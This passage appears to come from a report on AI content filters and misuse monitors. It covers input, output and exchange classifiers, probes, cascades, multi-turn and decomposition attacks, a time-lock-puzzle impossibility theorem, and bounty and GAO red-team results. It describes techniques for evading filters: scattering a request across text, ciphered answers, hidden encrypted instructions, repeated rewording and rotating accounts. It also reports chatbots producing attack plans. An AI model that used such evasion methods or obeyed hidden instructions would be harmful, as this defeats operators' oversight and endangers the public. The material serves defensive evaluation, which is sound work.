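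Operators usually filter speech by transcribing it first. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* says the company checks generated videos by running safety models on the frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. This lets an operator reuse text and image filters, but the filters inherit any transcription errors, which are likely to be more common with strong accents, background noise and less widely spoken languages. A transcript also loses tone of voice, so a threat and a joke may look the same. In a live conversation, the listener may hear part of a harmful answer before the filter can check the words. Checking video frames one at a time can also miss harm that is apparent only from the movement between them.

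### Generated images

An image generator's input filter reads a description, which may contain nothing harmful even if the resulting picture does. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a BBC story, reports that the British security company Mindgard got violent and sexualised images from ChatGPT with a prompt that didn't directly ask for them. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard said it then found other ways around them. A filter that checks the finished picture doesn't depend on recognising every such prompt.

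OpenAI's image system checks both ends. A language model first checks the request against the company's policies. The monitor then reads the text and any uploaded images, and finally checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. These are some of the results for the larger of its two 2.5 models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The last column is the number of blocked prompts divided by the number that were either blocked or led to an unsafe image:

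| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe results stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Most of the prompts led to a safe image, so the low overall rate of unsafe images isn't due to blocking alone. Sexual content is the exception, because the system blocked nearly nine out of ten of those prompts. In the wrongdoing category, the system stopped only about 78% of the unsafe results. The true shares of unsafe results stopped may be lower, since some of the blocked prompts might have led to safe images.

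The samples are small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with one unsafe image out of 193 prompts, and those for wrongdoing with seven out of 245. None of the differences in unsafe images shown between this version and the previous one was statistically significant, and OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors.

Small percentages matter because people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's November announcement of a newer version, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 100,000 were like the test prompts, and the new version performed like the 2.5 model, users would receive about 440 unsafe images a week.

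OpenAI's test used a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) is the study behind October's press coverage of explicit output from OpenAI's and Google's image models. It reports that up to 13% of its attack prompts produced a violation that people confirmed, while the success rate of earlier methods fell to almost zero under the same checks.

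Image filters can learn shortcuts, as text filters do. Xie, Xie and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* that classifiers can miss sexual or other unsafe content when harmless parts of the surrounding scene change. An operator therefore needs test images that vary the background as well as the subject.

Some harms call for a dedicated filter. Many services look for child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a list of known images, but a newly generated image won't be on it. OpenAI released a new detection tool for such material in November 2026, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

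### A theoretical limit

Each of these remedies closes one gap. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some possible models, no number of them could close every gap.

Their main theorem starts with a program G that can write very many different harmless prompts. The filter may learn from real data and from the model's responses, but it doesn't have full access to the model's architecture and weights when in use. It must accept nearly all of G's prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. The theorem states that for any such G, there is a second program G′, about as fast as G, whose prompts can make some language model M′ produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish these prompts from G's.

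The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can seal quickly but that takes a set amount of computing time to open, even with many computers working in parallel. The version in the proof relies on the function

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret primes p and q, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known way to compute f is to square r again and again, t times in a row. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

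If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77, and an outsider has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. Someone who knows the primes can divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, get a remainder of 4 and compute 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the outsider needs a long time, but the shortcut is still quick.

In the proof, G′ uses the answer to such a puzzle as the key for encrypting a harmful instruction. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits. Language models use random bits to choose among likely next words, so G′ uses these bits instead to write an innocent-looking prompt in the style of G. M′ recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't recover the instruction from the harmless-looking prompt.

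The theorem therefore applies only when the filter has less computing time than the model. If the model can spend time t on the puzzle and the filter can't, only the model can open it. A filter with as much time as M′ could open it too. Ball and colleagues consider the weaker filter the realistic case, since an operator who had a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use it in place of the model. Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because operators want to keep costs and delays low.

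Ball and colleagues also prove related results under other assumptions:

| Type of filter | Which filters fail | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | those significantly faster than the model | time-lock puzzles |
| Checks prompts, while attacker and model share a secret key | all that run in polynomial time | one-way functions |
| Checks prompts, while the model has a public key | all that run in polynomial time | public-key encryption |
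| Checks answers | all efficient ones, even those slower than the model | time-lock puzzles |
| Rewrites prompts | efficient ones limited to certain edits | a watermark that survives those edits |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual definition of "efficient" in theoretical computer science. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second and third results cover stronger filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker.

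The result on answers depends on an unusual definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution, even though it reads like a safe answer. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. So the theorem doesn't rule out the film magazine catching a plainly written spoiler in an answer, however well the reader disguised the request. The result on rewriting applies to remedies such as normalisation, which edit the prompt before the model reads it. It assumes a kind of watermark, a hidden mark in the text, that nobody can yet fully prove secure.

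The theorems show that certain models exist in principle, and M′ is designed to look for hidden instructions and obey them. Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour is contrived, but reply that attacks which first seemed artificial have later caused real damage. In the example they cite, thieves in 2016 exploited a flaw once thought purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Such cases are a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything.

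But the theorems don't show how often attacks on existing products succeed, or how much skill, time and money they require. They are consistent with a filter that stops 99.9% of real attacks and with one that stops none. The theorems also don't rule out probes, because they concern filters outside the model. If a model has to decode an instruction before following it, a probe may be able to read the result without doing the decoding itself, as the probes in the cipher experiment did.

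## Judging the question, the answer or both together

A filter can interpret every word correctly and still miss the harm if it reads only the question or only the answer. Suppose a reader asks the film magazine's assistant who the murderer is in a new thriller, and the assistant answers, "The gardener." An output filter that sees only this answer can't detect that it gives away the ending. An input filter sees the question, but must allow or block it before the assistant answers. If the assistant would have refused to reveal the ending, blocking the question would annoy the reader without preventing a spoiler.

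### What separate filters miss

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, combined an input filter with an output filter. A language model wrote their training data from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and block.

An input filter can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on it, but it has to predict how the model will answer. An output filter depends less on recognising a disguised request. In Anthropic's tests, the output filter did better on kinds of disguise that were missing from the training data than on familiar ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* suggests two reasons. The new disguises changed the requests but not necessarily the answers, so the output filter was still classifying familiar material. They also tended to make the model's answers worse, which probably made the answers look more suspicious.

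Anthropic knew that an output filter would struggle with answers that make sense only when read with the request, so it trained the input filter to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model. On a sample of prompts from its red-teaming programme, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's trained refusals alone. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%.

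In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people still got past at least one question, and four got detailed answers to all eight. One of the four found a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most of the target questions in a domain. Ciphers aimed at the output filter were among the most successful methods.

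In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses. First, an attacker can scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless text and have the model reassemble it. The input filter detects no passage that looks harmful, because the request is in one piece only after the model has started working on it. (Splitting a request over several messages has a similar effect.) Second, an attacker can have the model disguise its answer so that only someone who has read the request can understand it. The output filter checks the answer without the request, so the answer appears to be a harmless text about something else.

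Using both methods together gets past both filters, even if each filter does well in its own tests. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because neither filter has the information it needs.

These methods give the attacker worse answers, since the model has to decode the request and disguise its answer while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack of this kind and 49% under another. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

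The loss of accuracy matters more for a project with many steps. If each step needed one correct answer and errors were independent, the normal model would get five steps in a row right 22% of the time, compared with about 0.4% and 3% under the two attacks. A beginner also couldn't easily tell which step was wrong. But the gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

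### Reading the exchange as a whole

To fix this, they replaced the two filters with one exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, as an input filter would. Once the model starts to answer, the classifier also checks each new batch of tokens together with the request and everything the model has written so far. It keeps its earlier calculations in memory, so it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for every batch.

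Judging the question and answer together helps with both weaknesses. A scattered request often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it, and a disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising it. In the film magazine example, an exchange classifier would read "The gardener" directly after the question about the murderer.

Cunningham and colleagues made the new classifier by giving their usual input filter, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, the answer as well as the request. They didn't train it specially for exchanges, so any improvement didn't come from new training data. Reading both halves may not explain all of the improvement, though. The old output filter was a smaller model than Haiku, and a larger one might have judged the answers better even without the request. The larger model also meant that the exchange classifier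 needed 50% more compute to run than the old pair.

### Cutting the cost with cascades and probes

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues ran two exchange classifiers in sequence, which they call a cascade. They set the threshold of the first, which was about a third the size of the second, to flag the vast majority of known attacks. At that threshold, it escalated about 10% of traffic to the second.

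The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a more efficient version of the larger classifier, which alone cut compute by a factor of three. The small first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read everything, so a further large reduction required a more efficient first stage.

A probe is far cheaper because it reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed. At each token t, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

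p_t = σ(z_t), where z_t = W·ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the list of the model's activations at that token across all layers, and W contains one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant b to get a raw score z_t. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a large positive score comes close to 100%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

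A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. In training, the probe therefore averages its scores over the last M tokens:

average score at t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M.

The best results came from averaging the scores of about 16 tokens (M ≈ 16). If 15 of them score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm, although the odd token would look almost certainly harmful if judged alone. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

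Training has another difficulty, which is that each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that shared paragraph, since it appears under both labels. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight in training that rises steeply with its average score:

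weight of token t ∝ e^(average score at t).

A token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can rate the shared opening as harmless and react only when the harmful part begins. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it. This suits a filter that runs while the model is writing, because a single flag ends the answer.

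The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming. It did almost as well as the larger external classifier and better than the smaller one, but it flagged more harmless science questions than either.

The final system uses the probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

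final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The final decision therefore depends on both stages. If the probe gives a mildly suspicious score of 2 and the classifier gives a confident −3, the final score is −0.25, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's.

During December 2025, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the 0.38% came from a different test, which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third.

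### How strong is the red-team evidence?

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version of the system. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it answered at least six of the eight with half the detail of an unguarded model. The fourth and fifth columns below are calculated from their counts:

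| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Expected at the first system's rate | Chance of so few at that rate | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | – | – | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 4.2 | 21% | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 10.6 | 5% | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.7 | 12% | 0.050% | 3.5 |

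Per query, participants found less than half as many vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier as in the separate filters. But the numbers are small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries should produce about 4.2 vulnerabilities. If finds occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of two or fewer is

e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21.

An exchange classifier no better than the old filters would therefore do this well about 20% of the time. The first system's rate is uncertain because it is based on only 13 finds, and allowing for that raises the chance to about 25%.

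The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together. All three read the request and the answer jointly, and participants found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 18.6 expected from the first rate. Allowing for the uncertainty in that rate, a difference this large would arise by chance 4% to 5% of the time. So the redesign as a whole probably made attacks harder, but the counts can't show how much each change contributed.

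The campaigns also differed in ways not included in this calculation. The old filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. The extra help and money should have led to more finds, which makes the low counts more impressive. But Anthropic also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. If participants then made more queries per find, the rate would fall even if the filters were no better.

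Universal jailbreaks, which get answers to all eight questions, are the more serious concern. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old system were universal, and finding one took 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours to find. No paid participant found one for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

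Participants also found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the experts who had beaten the cascade also tried this version. Given that experts beat the cascade, the result is good evidence that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but weak evidence that none exists. Automated attacks have also improved, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal of building an internal method at least as good as its bounty participants.

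### Why a second layer helps less than multiplication suggests

Operators often justify several layers of filters by multiplying their miss rates. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful items and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if both miss exactly the same items, together they still miss 10%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that read the same input:

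joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the filters' errors. With both miss rates at 10%, this simplifies to 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.3, which sounds modest, gives a joint miss rate of 3.7%, nearly four times the result for independent errors.

Two filters may make the same errors because they learned from similar data, or because some harmful items are hard for any filter to recognise. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often filters for agents' actions make the same errors. Two prompted judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

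A set of 174 word rules worked much better as a second layer, even though it missed 13.4% of the actions on its own. The rules and one of those judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The rules match patterns in the text while the judge assesses its meaning, so they are less likely to fail on the same items.

This result probably overstates how well the rules work. Their developers had used one of the three test collections for tuning and had added rules after seeing misses in another. On the third collection, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions, and their errors were no longer close to independent of the judges' errors. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

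A filter can improve without catching anything that the other filters miss. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth (counting a referral to a human reviewer as a miss), but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, but it caught a few that the judges had let through. The film magazine should therefore test a proposed second filter on the spoilers that its first filter misses, because the second filter's overall recall may come mostly from spoilers that the first already catches.

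Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and measured each separately before attacking the whole system. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through the whole system than predicted from the separate measurements. The system also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Separate measurements can mislead partly because some safeguards alter the prompt, so the next one receives different input from what it received when tested alone.

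Probes may work well with external classifiers because they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on attacks correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the same data they tested it on, which somewhat favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

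Anthropic adds that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its final output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment suggests that this depends on what the attacker knows. One of their probes had an AUC of 0.93 on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, yet it blocked none of the attack prompts. Their attack program could check each candidate prompt against the probe and keep only those that passed. Participants in Anthropic's programme had no access to the probe's scores, and they faced a much more capable model with a probe that read all of its layers.

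### Text that reaches the user before the verdict

An output filter or exchange classifier can check the complete answer before the user sees any of it, check it in pieces as the model writes, or check it afterwards. The first option is the safest but makes the user wait. In a sample of Claude conversations from 2025, the average answer was about 607 tokens long. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait about 12 seconds for the first word. Holding back 16 tokens at a time would reduce that wait to about a third of a second.

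Most chat assistants therefore stream their answers, so a streaming filter has to judge unfinished text. The output filter in the first Constitutional Classifiers system predicted after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful. If its score exceeded the threshold, the system stopped the answer, but the user kept the text that had already appeared.

To measure how much harm this allows, Anthropic took 10,000 full answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For answers that the output filter had blocked, the researchers cut the text where the filter would have stopped it. A language model then judged the visible part already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. A test that checks only whether the filter eventually raised a flag would count all 117 as successful blocks. Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks this way when they compared probes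 with other classifiers on saved exchanges, and they acknowledge that it may understate the attackers' success.

Smoothing makes a filter slower to react. Suppose a probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, and the text changes from harmless tokens scoring −2 to harmful ones scoring 4. The average stays below zero until the sixth harmful token. An operator can shorten the window, but single odd tokens will then cause more false alarms.

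A few tokens hardly matter if the harm lies in a long set of instructions, since a reader learns almost nothing from the first six words of a laboratory procedure. For the film magazine, two words are enough to spoil the thriller, so the magazine would do better to accept a short delay and hold back each sentence until the filter has checked it.

The software that acts on a filter's verdict also needs testing. During the first red-teaming programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The filter had flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. That is roughly 95 words, enough for a substantial part of a technical answer.

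A check that runs after the answer can draw on the most information but can't undo what has already happened. The self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues added to Claude runs at this stage and records the kind of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which helps the company act against the accounts involved and improve its other filters. It is much less useful for an agent that is about to delete a database, because the operator needs the verdict before the command runs.

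## Requests spread over many messages, attempts or accounts

An exchange classifier can recognise "The gardener" as a spoiler because it checks the question and answer together. But a patient reader could get the same spoiler from three exchanges that each look harmless. The reader asks who plays the gardener, then what the sequel is about (the murderer's escape from prison), and finally who stars in it as the murderer. The film magazine's assistant answers questions like these every day. The first and last answers name the same actor, which reveals that the gardener is the murderer, but a filter that judges one exchange at a time doesn't connect them.

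*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses the term "decomposition attack" for splitting a harmful goal into smaller requests that together accomplish it, although none does so alone. The harmful tasks in the benchmark have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. If each part looks like ordinary traffic, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate will flag each one about 1% of the time, so all seven parts get through with a probability of 0.99^7, or 93%.

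Splitting a request takes some skill because the attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, but some attackers evidently manage it. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that Cisco's Talos research group found split tasks in attackers' prompt logs.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep rewording the whole request until one version gets through. If a filter misses a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

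1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again 63%. Having to make that many attempts is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand, but much less of one for someone with a program that writes and sends the prompts.

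Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always gives the same text the same score, resending a blocked request unchanged will never work. The miss rate may also be an average over very different requests. Suppose a filter always blocks half of the requests people try and misses the other half 2% of the time on each attempt. Its average miss rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request have a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance.

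Attempts can also depend on each other in other ways that favour the attacker, who can learn from each block and choose a better wording next time. The model itself may also respond less safely over a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations to a depth of 101 and found that models gave fewer safe responses as users persisted. The study measured the models' answers, not filters, and does not attribute the decline to length alone.

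### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as would-be attackers to test four of the most used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the power grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced plans, each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

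The prompts triggered safeguards every time, such as refusals, removed information and suspended accounts, but the testers got past them with techniques that GAO calls common. If the testers had stopped at the first refusal, they would have counted all four platforms as safe.

One scenario per platform is not enough to estimate a failure rate. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, made the same point to reporters. GAO did not test every step of the plans, and it found mistakes in some details. OpenAI and Google replied that the tests used older models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from its system.

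GAO doesn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan. It assigned the platforms to scenarios at random and labelled them A to D, according to the blog post Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), so customers can't use the results to choose between the chatbots. The results also don't separate the effect of the models' trained refusals from that of the filters around them, so they don't show which needs more work.

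GAO's concern is that the chatbots combined existing information into a plan within hours, when this would otherwise take weeks or months. A filter that looks for rare or secret knowledge could miss such a plan, because every fact in it may be public.

### Cisco's multi-turn figures

Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single prompts with longer conversations in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). It sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models and also made 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The failure rate rose from 2.2% on single prompts to 11.2% on multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

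By contrast, Amazon's Nova Lite had a failure rate about 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. The extra turns alone would not easily explain this drop. Each model faced only about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, so the conversations can't have been one-for-one versions of the 2,006 single prompts. The gap between a model's two rates therefore partly reflects which requests each test used.

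Settings also affected the results, with Grok 4.1 Fast failing on 88% of multi-turn attacks with its reasoning mode off and 43% with it on. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters a finished product would have, so the figures are evidence about trained refusals, not guardrails.

Press coverage blurred this distinction. In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gave a success rate of 88%, which matches the highest rate in Cisco's May report. That rate covers many kinds of harmful request, not only biology. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* attributes it to Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. In the same test, the rates for the Claude models were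 between 11% and 16%.

### Filters that read the whole conversation

Giving the filter the whole conversation is the obvious remedy for split requests, and many guard models accept one. Their recall falls as harmless text builds up around the harmful part, however. *LongGuard* (2026) hid harmful passages in harmless text of various lengths and tested 15 guard models, which lost more than half their recall on average. These are the average shares of harmful passages that six of the guards caught:

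| Surrounding text | 250 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese text | 71.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% |

*LongGuard* attributes the drop to the shrinking share of the text that is harmful, not to length itself. Checking the text in overlapping windows would raise that share but could separate the parts of a split request. Two adjustments that require no retraining helped, and the better one raised the six guards' average F1 on conversations from 47 to 71. But each test text contained a passage that was harmful by itself, and a well-split request may not contain one.

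Rereading the whole conversation after each message also takes a lot of compute. For n messages of m tokens each, the filter reads m × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. For 50 messages of 200 tokens each, that is 255,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 if the filter read every message once. A filter can avoid much of this repetition by storing earlier calculations, as exchange classifiers can do. It can also shorten the conversation first. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains guard models on conversations compressed to about 5% of their original length, although compression could remove the detail that connects two parts of a request.

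A filter can also remember a running score instead of the text. A simple version is

R_t = 0.9 × R_(t−1) + s_t,

where s_t is the suspicion score of message t and R_t is the running score after it. Suppose the threshold is 1. A single message with a score of 0.9 wouldn't reach it, but a series of messages scoring 0.2 each would cross it on the seventh. Harmless messages in between let the score decay, so a slow attacker may stay below the threshold. The operator can lengthen the filter's memory by replacing 0.9 with 0.97, but then an ordinary conversation whose messages score only 0.05 each would cross the threshold after 31 messages.

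*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested CRA-Net, a trained model that accumulates risk over a conversation. On conversations written by people, CRA-Net had an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.997 for Qwen3Guard and 0.695 for a small version of Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard needs the full transcript, so the case for CRA-Net is based more on running cost and early detection than on accuracy. The study did not use one public dataset as its main comparison because conversation length was correlated with the labels, so a filter could have scored well by treating long conversations as harmful.

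### Catching a split request in time

Pramod and colleagues tested whether and when a monitor catches a split request. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. For split requests, they started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks that earlier researchers had divided into parts. Google's model Gemma 4 acted as the agent and simulated the results of its tool calls.

For each harmful run, the benchmark marks a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's goal. In one example the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 would interrupt the agent without good reason, and a flag on message 71 would come too late. These are the results for four monitors, each a version of Gemma 4 with different instructions, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless runs:

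| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests caught | First flag inside the window | AUC on prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The whole conversation | the intent of all the tasks together | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The whole conversation | the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Quotes picked out of the conversation | the quotes | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

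Reading the whole conversation reduced the miss rate from 22% to about 5%. Even the monitor that read one message at a time did fairly well, probably because it read the agent's messages rather than the user's. Agents often state what they are about to do, and many runs included a harmful step well before the final one. A filter that reads only the user's separate requests would have less evidence to use.

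The monitor that judged overall intent caught the most split requests but was no better than chance on prompt injections, where the user's own intent is innocent. Having it judge the agent's current action instead fixed this and barely reduced recall on split requests.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. They often fell on preparatory steps, so some may be useful warnings to a human reviewer but poor reasons to stop an agent. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold on the test data. Setting the threshold beforehand lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 points on average.

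The 10% limit on false alarms is far too loose for automatic blocking, but a monitor that meets it could still serve as the first stage of a cascade.

Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful runs in which the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions on most models. An account-level system that counts such flags would penalise people for requests the model had refused. That may be reasonable if they were trying to do harm, but the operator should record the refusal with the flag.

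One model wrote every run in the benchmark, and language models labelled where the harm begins. The benchmark does not test attackers who adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) on a harder case, in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

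### Monitoring accounts and traffic

A score tied to one conversation is lost when the user starts another, so operators also keep records by account. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

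Suspending accounts reduces k, the number of attempts in the repetition formula. If an operator suspends an account at its third flag, an attacker whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has about a 3% chance of getting through with one account. With 34 accounts, the attacker has 102 attempts and a 64% chance.

Operators try to link accounts, for example through payment details, network addresses or very similar prompts. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted a supposed think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much broader operation. A filter that judged the posts one at a time would have had little reason to block them. Careless linking can get innocent users suspended together, because people in the same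 office or household share networks and payment cards.

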